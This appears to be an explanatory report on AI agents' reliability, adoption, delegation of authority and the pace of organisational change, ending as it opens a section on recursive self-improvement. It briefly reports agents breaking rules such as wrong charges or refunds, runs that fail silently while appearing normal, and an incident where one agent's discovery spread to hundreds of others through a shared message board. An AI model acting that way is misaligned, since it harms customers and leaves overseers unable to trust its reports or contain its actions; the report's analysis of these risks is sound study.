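| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. Discrimination is the agent's ability to give higher confidence to tasks it succeeds on than to tasks it fails.

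One study ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but reliability improved only slightly. Most models handled tool faults well, but many still did worse when someone reworded the instructions. The models' confidence came to match their overall success rate more closely, but on the general-assistant tasks it did not become noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation.

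A model that always fails a task gets a perfect consistency score of 1, while a better model that succeeds half the time gets 0. Some of the flat trend may therefore reflect models starting to solve tasks they previously couldn't.

Later studies mostly confirm that a single run is a poor guide. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times:

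| Model | Average success | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Opus 5 behaves much more like agent A, with a large group of tasks it gets right every time. If it had a 66.5% chance on every attempt at every task, it would almost never pass a task 20 times in a row. Qwen is closer to agent B, since it passed 89% of the tasks at least once. In many failed runs, the agent made valid changes to the records and finished normally, so a user would have seen no sign of trouble.

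The most capable agent isn't always the most reliable. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test on unfamiliar software, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs, against 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra solved 15 tasks in all five runs, and Opus only 9. Averages can hide this instability. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that 18% to 46% of results changed, depending on the model, yet gains and losses nearly cancelled out across all its repeated tasks.

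Another result suggests that agents sometimes lack ability as well as consistency. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) added hazards to the environments where agents worked, and the success rate of the five best models fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. Thirteen models had four attempts at each task, and every one of them had more tasks that it failed on all four attempts than tasks that it completed on only some. Rabanser and colleagues had found agents fairly robust to faults but warned that their tests covered only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

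### How much authority to delegate

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents with more autonomy need to be more reliable. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant if someone reviews its work, but it is unacceptable if it works unsupervised.

The acceptable failure rate also depends on the cost of a failure. Suppose a person can check an action for €2 and always catches a mistake. If a mistaken refund costs €50, checking pays for itself only when the agent gets more than 4% of refunds wrong. If a mistake would destroy a database worth €1 million, checking pays for itself when the agent fails more than once in 500,000 actions.

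Testing can't easily establish rates that low. After n runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. An agent that succeeds 20 times out of 20, the standard in Li and colleagues' experiment, could still have a failure rate as high as 14% on that task. Showing that an agent destroys a database less than once in 500,000 attempts would take about 1.5 million runs without a failure under realistic conditions, so it is much easier to withhold permission to delete the database.

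An agent's authority should therefore depend more on the action than on the agent's average score. An agent might be allowed to read records and make easily undone changes on its own, but need approval for large payments or deletions. Averages are especially misleading because, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out, most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes setting minimum results before testing and keeping the measures separate, so that a good score for task success can't make up for broken rules.

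People could delegate more to agents that were better at telling which cases they were likely to get wrong, because the agents could pass those cases to a person and handle the rest alone. A bank whose agents do this poorly has to choose cases for review in some other way, such as by payment size.

These calculations also assume that agents fail independently. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others through the message board, so testing each agent alone would have underestimated the risk. A company running many agents also has to limit what they can access as a group, including any shared service where one agent can leave a message for another.

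## How widely agents are used

By late 2026 most large companies used agents somewhere, but few workers used them regularly and few companies let them finish a job without asking. Surveys often obscure this because companies at any of at least four stages can say they use agents. In an accounts department, for example, an employee might try an agent on a few old invoices. A year later the whole team might use it every day to match invoices with orders. The department might then let it pay bills under €200 without approval. Eventually the company might redesign the work so that suppliers send invoices straight to the agent and staff handle only the disputes.

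### Four measures of use

Official statistics are the most careful source, but they mostly cover AI in general. One exception is *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It found that 16% used AI and that 7% of those used agents, or about 1% of all businesses. That figure is surely out of date, because the interviews ended in May 2025 and Stein found that downloads of MCP servers rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

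Newer company-wide figures on agents come from businesses that sell research, advice or software. PYMNTS's *51% of Executives Say Internal Barriers Hold AI Back More Than Technology* covers large US companies. The Irish Times' *Are Irish companies artificial intelligence sceptics?* (2026) reports a survey of workers by the consultancy PwC, and News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of executives by Deloitte, another consultancy. *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*, from the Russian trade site Sostav, covers a survey by Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian IT company. The best evidence on daily use is an OECD survey of all generative AI, reported in Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026).

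| Measure | Result | Who answered | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | About 1% of UK businesses use agents | 3,500 businesses | February to May 2025 | DSIT |
| Any use | 6% of workers use agents | Workers worldwide | December 2025 | PwC, in The Irish Times |
| Any use | 89% of large US companies use agents | Large US companies, number not given | November 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Regular use | Under 10% of adults use any generative AI for work daily | Nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries | December 2026 | OECD, in Nairametrics |
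| Acting without approval | 10% of companies let agents make decisions in several functions without a person's approval | Over 1,300 executives in 25 countries | 2026 | TCS, in Sostav |
| Rebuilt work | 15% of companies run coordinated agents at scale; 5% call their processes highly prepared for agents | 501 US business leaders | April to June 2026 | Deloitte, in News Anyway |

Fewer than 10% of adults use any generative AI for work daily, according to the OECD, so even fewer can be using agents for work that often. The share among people with jobs will be somewhat higher.

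The gap between 1% and 89% partly reflects different survey dates, but it also depends on whom the researchers asked. Surveys of AI in general show the same pattern. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) put AI use at about 18% of US firms in April 2026, based on responses from about 117,000 businesses to the US Census Bureau. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 41% of individuals use generative AI for work. A survey of senior executives found that 78% of US firms use AI, according to the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS). Executives tend to count any use anywhere in the company. Company size matters too, because a count of firms gives a bakery with six staff the same weight as a bank.

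Deloitte sorted companies into those testing a few agents (42%), those expanding their use (43%) and those running them at scale (15%). These add up to 100%, with no category for companies without agents, so the 15% is probably a share of companies that have agents. A company can also run many agents without changing how it works. Only 31% of the leaders expected to have rebuilt their processes around agents by 2028, though 74% expected it by 2030.

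Only consultancies have estimated how far organisations have rebuilt work around agents. For AI in general, the UK's Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more staff used it, but only 10% of those users, or about 3.5% of all businesses that size, used it extensively. Cyprus Mail's *Euro area firms embrace AI but deep adoption still limited* (2026) reports a similar gap in a European Central Bank study of about 6,000 firms in 2025, where around 70% used AI and 7% called their use significant. Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work* (2026) reports a far higher figure from Deloitte's late 2025 survey of over 3,200 leaders at large organisations, about a third of whom reported deep changes such as new products or redesigned processes.

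### What the tools are for

Installed tools give a more direct view of what agents can do. Stein searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, unrelated code and servers without clearly described tools left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, all from November 2024 to February 2026.

A language model then sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, such as a file or a bank balance. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Stein linked the tools to jobs using the US Department of Labor's catalogue of tasks and occupations, and used earlier data from Anthropic for a comparison with chatbot conversations.

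| Kind of work | Share of agent tools | Share of server downloads | Share of Claude chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | 67% | 90% | 52% |
| Business, finance and customer service | 18% | 5% | 11% |
| Science and technical analysis | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| Art and culture | 3% | under 1% | 15% |
| Education and personnel | 1% | under 1% | 8% |

About 1.8% of the world's workers are in computer and mathematical occupations, so agents serve a very small part of the economy. Chatbots have spread much more evenly.

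Action tools, which let AI agents do more than read data, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The growth came especially from general tools for operating a browser or a whole computer. About half of the published tools only read data. Most action tools serve jobs with medium stakes, such as administering computer systems. Tools for high-stakes jobs usually handle the safer parts, so a medical tool may process images but not authorise prescriptions. The main exception is finance, where the number of servers with payment tools grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

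Developers increasingly use agents to build these tools as well. The share of new servers that showed signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

Downloads show only that a server was installed, though, and the agent may never call its tools. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download records, and credited each download to every tool on the server. A coding agent that starts on a fresh virtual machine every morning may reinstall the same server each time, so 14 million downloads could come from far fewer users. The shift towards action is more reliable than the exact percentages, partly because it also appears among servers from registered companies such as PayPal and Google. Action tools rose from 21% to 71% of downloads in that group.

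### How long agents run and how often people step in

AI companies can see how people use agents after installing them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of turns in Claude Code, from the user's message until Claude stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September 2025, and the figure then fell slightly.

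Turn lengths grew smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that users were giving agents less freedom than existing models could handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". That is plausible, but Anthropic sells the product and benefits when people delegate more. The turn lengths also aren't comparable with METR's time horizons, which measure how long tasks would take a person.

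Claude Code asks for approval before every action unless the user changes the settings. New users gave it full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. They seem to have moved from approving each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in. Some of the difference may arise because people who never trusted the agent had less reason to keep using it.

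Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who makes the decisions in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts, and each led to around ten actions by the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Prompts from experts in the subject led to about 12 actions each, compared with five for novices. The study left out runs with no user present, which make up a substantial share of activity, so it probably understates how independently agents work.

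Other companies also build agents on Anthropic's models. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by these agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, probably because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one. Claude itself classified the calls, often without seeing the customer's wider system.

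According to TechRadar's *'The EU’s next chapter in AI is agentic'*, agents produced 55% of the output tokens of OpenAI's business customers in the EU in 2026. This share of text can overstate how often agents are used, because they write a lot. If an agent session uses 20 times as many tokens as a chat, agents could produce 55% of tokens in only about 6% of sessions.

### The gap between use and permission

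In the PYMNTS survey that found 89% of large US companies using agents, 78% of respondents said they would limit agents to reading company directories, and only 20% would let them complete tasks, either with approval or alone. A system that looks up which colleague handles refunds and reports back is closer to a question-answering tool than to an agent, so the 89% probably includes a lot of software that takes no consequential action.

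Action tools nonetheless dominate the download figures. Most of them serve programmers, who can undo a bad edit far more easily than an accounts department can recover a payment to the wrong supplier.

Executives also doubt that they could control agents with wider access. In Deloitte's 2026 survey, 70% said that being unable to trust and govern agents was a barrier to using more of them, and only 26% considered their risk, security and governance ready. An accounts agent would need access to email, order records and the bank, but TCS found that only 9% of companies had agents that could safely coordinate work across applications. Many companies therefore let agents take only a few steps before a person steps in. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of organisations that had deployed agents set such a limit, typically ten steps or fewer.

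Kate Jensen, head of Americas at Anthropic, which sells AI agents, said the 2025 hype about agents in companies "turned out to be mostly premature", VentureBeat reports. She said many pilots failed to reach production.

Requiring approval also limits how much agents can do, even at a company that trusts them. In interactive sessions at Anthropic, Claude spends around 80% of the time waiting for a person, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. Faster agents would not help much there unless people also checked their work less or more quickly.

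### Who is ahead and who is behind

AI laboratories use agents far more than everyone else. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that the ratio was 19 to 1 in research teams, and that non-technical staff went from two coding-agent sessions a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026. These hours don't translate directly into finished work. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

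In a McKinsey survey from August 2026, 31% of technology professionals said their organisations used agents at scale for software development, the highest share for any kind of work, according to NDTV's *Firms Bet Big On Agentic AI, But Return-On-Investment Questions Remain*. People other than programmers are also using coding agents. Among the Claude Code users in Anthropic's June study, the fastest-growing groups outside software worked in management, sales and law. The share of sessions spent writing documents or analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%, while the share spent fixing code fell from 33% to 19%.

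For other industries, the official figures cover only AI in general. Bonney and colleagues found the highest use in information, professional services and finance, and lower use in manufacturing, retail and wholesale. In the UK, ONS reports AI use of 58% in information and communication and 13% in construction. DSIT's 2025 survey found 21% in finance and real estate combined, only a little above the 16% for all businesses and well below the 43% for information and communication.

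Agent use is growing faster at large companies than at smaller ones. McKinsey found that the share running agents at scale rose in a year from 27% to 40% among companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, but only from 21% to 22% among smaller ones. Small businesses that adopt AI may use it more extensively, though. In the ONS survey, 17% of AI-using businesses with fewer than ten staff used it extensively, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more.

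A country can also have high AI adoption but low agent use. More than 80% of Austrian firms used AI in the European Central Bank's study, among the highest rates in the euro area. Yet agents produced only 26% of the tokens of OpenAI's Austrian business customers, compared with 85% in Lithuania. OpenAI's customers may not be typical of either country, but the contrast suggests that general AI adoption is an unreliable measure of agent use.

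### Personal agents

Agents that run personal errands are much harder to count because, as Stein points out, user surveys often don't separate agents from other uses of language models. The OECD found that 60% to 75% of adults in most member and G20 countries use generative AI at least occasionally, but that includes people who only ask a chatbot for recipes.

Personal agents still appear to be a product for enthusiasts. Jeetu Patel, president of the network equipment company Cisco, told Inc. Russia that technical users quickly took up OpenClaw, an assistant that carries out tasks on its own, but that it was too complicated for everybody else. This is one executive's impression, and simpler products such as Meta's Muse could quickly attract a wider public.

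Tools for developers sometimes reach the public within months. An unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar connection to its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August, so users no longer had to install anything. Shopping tools could spread the same way, given the growth in payment tools, although many of those handle cryptocurrency rather than ordinary purchases. In early 2026, e-commerce made up at most a few per cent of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from other companies' software.

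Many people will first deal with an agent that belongs to someone else. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* mentions a dental practice where an agent now answers late-night calls that used to go to voicemail. Patients who make those calls are using an agent, but they probably wouldn't say so in a survey.

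## Whether agents will change organisations in years or in decades

Few companies have rebuilt their work around agents so far, and researchers disagree about whether that will take years or decades. They disagree mainly about how fast organisations can change, so better models alone may not settle the question.

### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for slow change in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they expect effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. They mean that AI has to go through the same stages as earlier technologies before it changes much. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for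 a World Bank conference, gives examples of each stage and of what slows it down:

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Language models | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | AI code editors | Products are less reliable than test scores suggest |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
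| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and habits change to suit | Products tailored to each user | Redesigning work and rewriting rules |

Safety matters most where mistakes can hurt people. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, repeats the essay's example of a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. A hospital that has been through this will probably test the next tool for longer.

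The later stages also slow the earlier ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within a few hours, because it could practise against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because each improvement depended on data from real roads. An agent that handles insurance claims is somewhere in between, because it can practise on old claims but can't find out how customers would have reacted to a different decision.

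People take time to learn to use new tools, even when they can access them instantly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) finds the same ordinary pattern in late 2026, with a few enthusiasts trying a tool while most people wait until its usefulness is obvious. Employees can't always wait, though, because a manager may decide when they start using a tool.

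Redesign can take longest, because many people have to agree to it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks.

Agents were far more capable by July 2026, but Narayanan (2026) still expected the economic changes to take a couple of decades. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan said that existing models have enormous economic potential. People will realise this potential gradually, he said, as they make the models reliable, connect them to other systems and change the law. Narayanan thinks an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without supervision.

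The keynote makes an exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, though more out of uncertainty than as a forecast. Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" something like that breaks the pattern, and the 2025 guide says it would make the whole thesis more likely to be wrong. But Narayanan also doubts that self-improvement would suddenly put everyone out of work, since a new medicine, for example, would still need trials that can involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

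Many AI researchers also expect a long delay between ability and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are shaky. The forecast for full automation was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey, and the wording of a question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

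### How factories took up electricity

The view that agents will take decades to change organisations is modelled on the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David did much to explain. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts that ran along the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done.

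Factories first used electric motors around 1883, mostly to turn the old shafts. In textile mills, one large motor might drive more than a thousand looms. Some owners then gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Eventually they gave every machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter, single-storey factories and run cranes overhead.

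| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery |
|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | about 78% |

Cheaper power was a small part of the benefit of electric drive, since driving the machines probably accounted for only about 5% of production costs. Manufacturers who switched often reported 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers, largely because materials moved through the factory faster.

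*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) shows that the wider benefits of electricity took decades to arrive. For about three decades, output in US manufacturing grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it, then over 5% a year faster between 1919 and 1929. Owners had waited to electrify because their old factories still worked and replacing them didn't pay, and grid electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914.

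Many companies now use agents the way those owners first used motors. Help Net Security's *The hardest part of agentic AI may be rebuilding the business*, which covers the Deloitte survey from the previous section, reports that many organisations add agents to existing workflows, which may pay off sooner than redesigning them. Even among organisations running agents at scale, only 46% considered their business processes ready. Leaders blamed poorly documented processes, scattered data, entrenched habits and a lack of expertise.

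However, the change was quicker and broader than the slow view suggests once it came. Electricity could easily have seemed a disappointment in 1915, but in the 1920s productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries. David and Wright attribute this partly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which made labour scarce. Industrial wages rose 50% to 70% relative to prices in a decade, which gave owners a strong reason to reorganise.

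The starting date for agents is also unclear. Counting forty years from ChatGPT's release in 2022 gives the 2060s. But companies have already spent decades putting their records and transactions on computers, and that may have been the slow part, in which case agents could change organisations sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor think this earlier work points to slower change, because companies have already made most of the easy gains with older technology.

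### Why agents could spread faster

To switch to electric power, a factory owner had to buy motors and often put up a new building. An agent can use the same websites and programs as employees, so a company can start without replacing its old software. The company may later want a faster connection than working through a screen, but it can see some benefit before it pays for a redesign.

Companies can also copy agents. Once one agent handles a type of insurance claim well, a company can start a thousand more that afternoon, whereas hiring and training a thousand employees would take months. *Lab vs. Life* mentions Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that Google could one day run a million copies of AI systems as good as its star engineers. Every copy has the same weaknesses, though, and an agent that knows one insurer's rules may be of little use to another.

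The biggest difference from electricity may be that agents can help install themselves, whereas people had to redesign factories around electric motors. An agent can read an old program, write the code that connects it to the accounts database, test the connection, and use years of emails to draft the missing description of a process. This would reduce two of the obstacles in Deloitte's survey, poor documentation and scattered data. It would do much less to change entrenched habits, and a manager would still have to decide which department loses its budget.

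Competition may force cautious companies to adopt agents faster than they would like. Start-ups have no old processes to redesign, and *Lab vs. Life* suggests that nimble start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, could outcompete the rest.

Agents may also affect the size of companies. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because buying each piece of work on the market has extra costs. A business has to find out who sells the work and at what price, negotiate a contract, and do it all again for the next job. Employing someone avoids much of this. A firm therefore tends to grow until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying that task outside.

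Suppose it costs a company €30 a job to find, bargain with and check an outside translator, and €20 to supervise one on its staff. The company therefore employs a translator. If agents can collect quotes from 200 freelancers and check the results, the outside cost might fall to €5, and the company would buy translations one at a time. But agents can also supervise, and if they cut the inside cost to €3, the work stays in the firm. Coase recognised that most inventions lower both costs and that the size of firms depends on which falls further. Agents could therefore lead to many tiny firms or a few enormous ones. Either would be a large change, and neither requires every existing company to reform itself.

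William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that change could come much faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they suggest that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, the 24 years from the first atomic bomb to the first Moon landing would take less than two and a half. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI contributes about as much to research as people do, the total would grow far faster than it ever has. People would still need as long as ever to deliberate and pass laws, which is a large part of what worries them.

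Their argument is mainly about invention, so it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. A century's worth of new medicines might still have to wait for trials. The argument is stronger for discoveries that organisations can use immediately, such as a better scheduling program.

### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, gives the effect of speeding up part of a process. If agents do a fraction f of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by:

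S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose a company takes ten days to approve a new supplier, and agents can do eight of those days' work ten times faster. Those eight days shrink to 0.8, so approval takes 2.8 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the agents took no time at all, the other two days would remain, so approval could be at most five times faster.

| Share of the work agents do | Speed-up if agents are 10 times faster | Limit with infinitely fast agents |
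|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The top row matches Narayanan's estimate that writing and debugging code was originally perhaps a third of a software engineer's job. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into the customer's systems and taking responsibility for it. If so, instant coding would make a project only 1.5 times faster. Agents can probably speed up more than a third of the job now that they also write specifications and test finished programs, but somebody still has to find out what the customer wants.

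Whether organisations can remove the remaining 20% depends on what it consists of. In the supplier example, the two days might be a day waiting for a manager's signature, half a day for a legal check and half a day for the bank to confirm the account. The company could drop the signature for small contracts, have its lawyers check only a sample, and contact the bank at the start instead of the end. If these changes cut the two days to half a day, approval would take 1.3 days, nearly eight times faster than the original process. The company could make these changes without a better agent, but someone with the authority to do so would have to accept a slightly higher risk of a bad supplier.

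Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI mostly speeds up steps that weren't bottlenecks, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place. This is convincing for medicine and law, but much less so for internal approvals that a company created and can abolish.

Some steps can't be hurried. If a medicine takes three years to design and ten to test, instant design makes the whole process only 1.3 times faster. But this calculation describes a single project. A company that could design medicines cheaply might test ten at once, if it could find the money and patients. Its output would rise a lot even though each medicine took nearly as long as before.

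The amount of work can also grow. Narayanan thinks deciding and checking are arguably taking up more of software engineers' time as coding gets faster, and a company that receives ten times as many proposals may need more managers to read them.

### Jobs and profits so far

If agents were already transforming organisations, employment might show it. The most detailed evidence is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10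 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them.

The cause is disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists attributed the original 2025 results to rising interest rates. That explanation now looks weaker, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. The declines are also concentrated in jobs where people use AI more to replace tasks than to assist with them. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that the gap is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys, and that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have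 become more sensitive to the choice of method.

SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the US and the UK. The Banque de France reports in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that other factors were involved.

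These studies rule out mass displacement so far, but they are a poor test of how fast agents change organisations, because a company can reorganise completely without changing its headcount. The divergence in the US and France also dates from around late 2022, when hardly any company used agents, so agents can't have started it. The studies found no effect on experienced workers, but a fall in hiring could take far longer to show up among them than among young workers. Everyone aged 22 to 25 leaves that age group within four years, so a fall in hiring shows up there quickly, whereas most people in their forties already have jobs.

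Company profits offer little evidence of rapid change. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025*, a survey from November 2025, 39% of respondents said AI had had any effect on their company's operating profit, and most of those put the effect at under 5%. The survey predates the strongest current agents, and profits may understate the change because companies that all adopt the same technology often have to pass the savings on to customers. Layoff announcements are even less reliable evidence. Narayanan says that in every case he and his colleagues examined, the company blaming AI for layoffs was under financial pressure.

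### Handing over authority in steps

Medicine is where the slow view expects the longest delays, yet regulators in Utah have found a way to remove a doctor's approval in stages. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the arrangement in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026):

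| Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

In the bottleneck formula, the doctor's approval is part of the remaining 20%, and most patients no longer need it once the system has a track record. The schedule depends on the number of patients, so a service that saw 50 a day would reach the final stage in ten days.

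However, the pilot collects little evidence. Even if the system makes no serious mistake with 500 patients, its true rate of serious mistakes could be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. That may be acceptable for acne creams but not for chemotherapy. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so the pilot fits Narayanan's rule that an unsupervised agent has to be either specialised or limited to low-stakes tasks. Utah already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, but renewing a prescription is easier than deciding on one.

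Staged authority could therefore spread quickly through low-risk work. Using it for riskier treatments would require many more patients at each stage and separate permission from each state.

### What would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new breakthrough in AI shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities improve rapidly. This makes their view hard to test in a laboratory. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners rethink long timelines if agents complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI systems automate more than half of AI research. Agents that can finish a work week's task are not far from the first threshold, but a hospital could go on working as before even after both were reached.

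Better tests concern what organisations do. Most leaders in Deloitte's survey expected to rebuild at least half of their processes around agents by 2030. If independent researchers found in 2030 that large, old companies had done so, the estimate of decades would be wrong for much of business. A rise in productivity growth across most industries by the early 2030s, like the one in the 1920s, would also be strong evidence against that estimate. So would a widening of the employment gap to include experienced workers, especially through dismissals. Narayanan and Kapoor have made one prediction with an early date, that the world in 2027 will look pretty much like the world in 2025, but people could argue indefinitely about whether it came true.

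The fast view would look less plausible if agents kept improving but people went on approving the same share of their actions. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be about a thousand times longer in three years, and it would be hard to explain slow change by a lack of ability. It would also count against the fast view if start-ups built around agents failed to take customers from older rivals, since competition is supposed to force cautious organisations to change. The same would be true in medicine if AI prescribers with clean records were still limited to acne creams and refills in 2030.

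## Whether agents speed up AI research itself

Estimates of how long organisations will take to adapt to agents mostly assume that the agents will change little in the meantime. That assumption fails if agents help build their own successors and each version arrives sooner than the last. Suppose a hospital tests an agent for 18 months before letting it schedule treatments. If the length of task that agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, the tested agent will no longer be on sale when the trial ends, and the best agents will be handling tasks 32 times as long as they could at the start. If progress were twice as fast, the tasks would be 1,024 times as long.

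This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but the term has two different meanings. OpenAI uses it for any process in which AI accelerates the development of future AI, which is already happening. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses it only for an AI system that designs and develops its successor with no human help, which is still some way off. An intelligence explosion is a loop so fast that AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or a few years.

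### When the loop speeds up and when it slows down

Economists who study growth often describe research with an equation like this:

progress rate = E^λ × A^(1−β)

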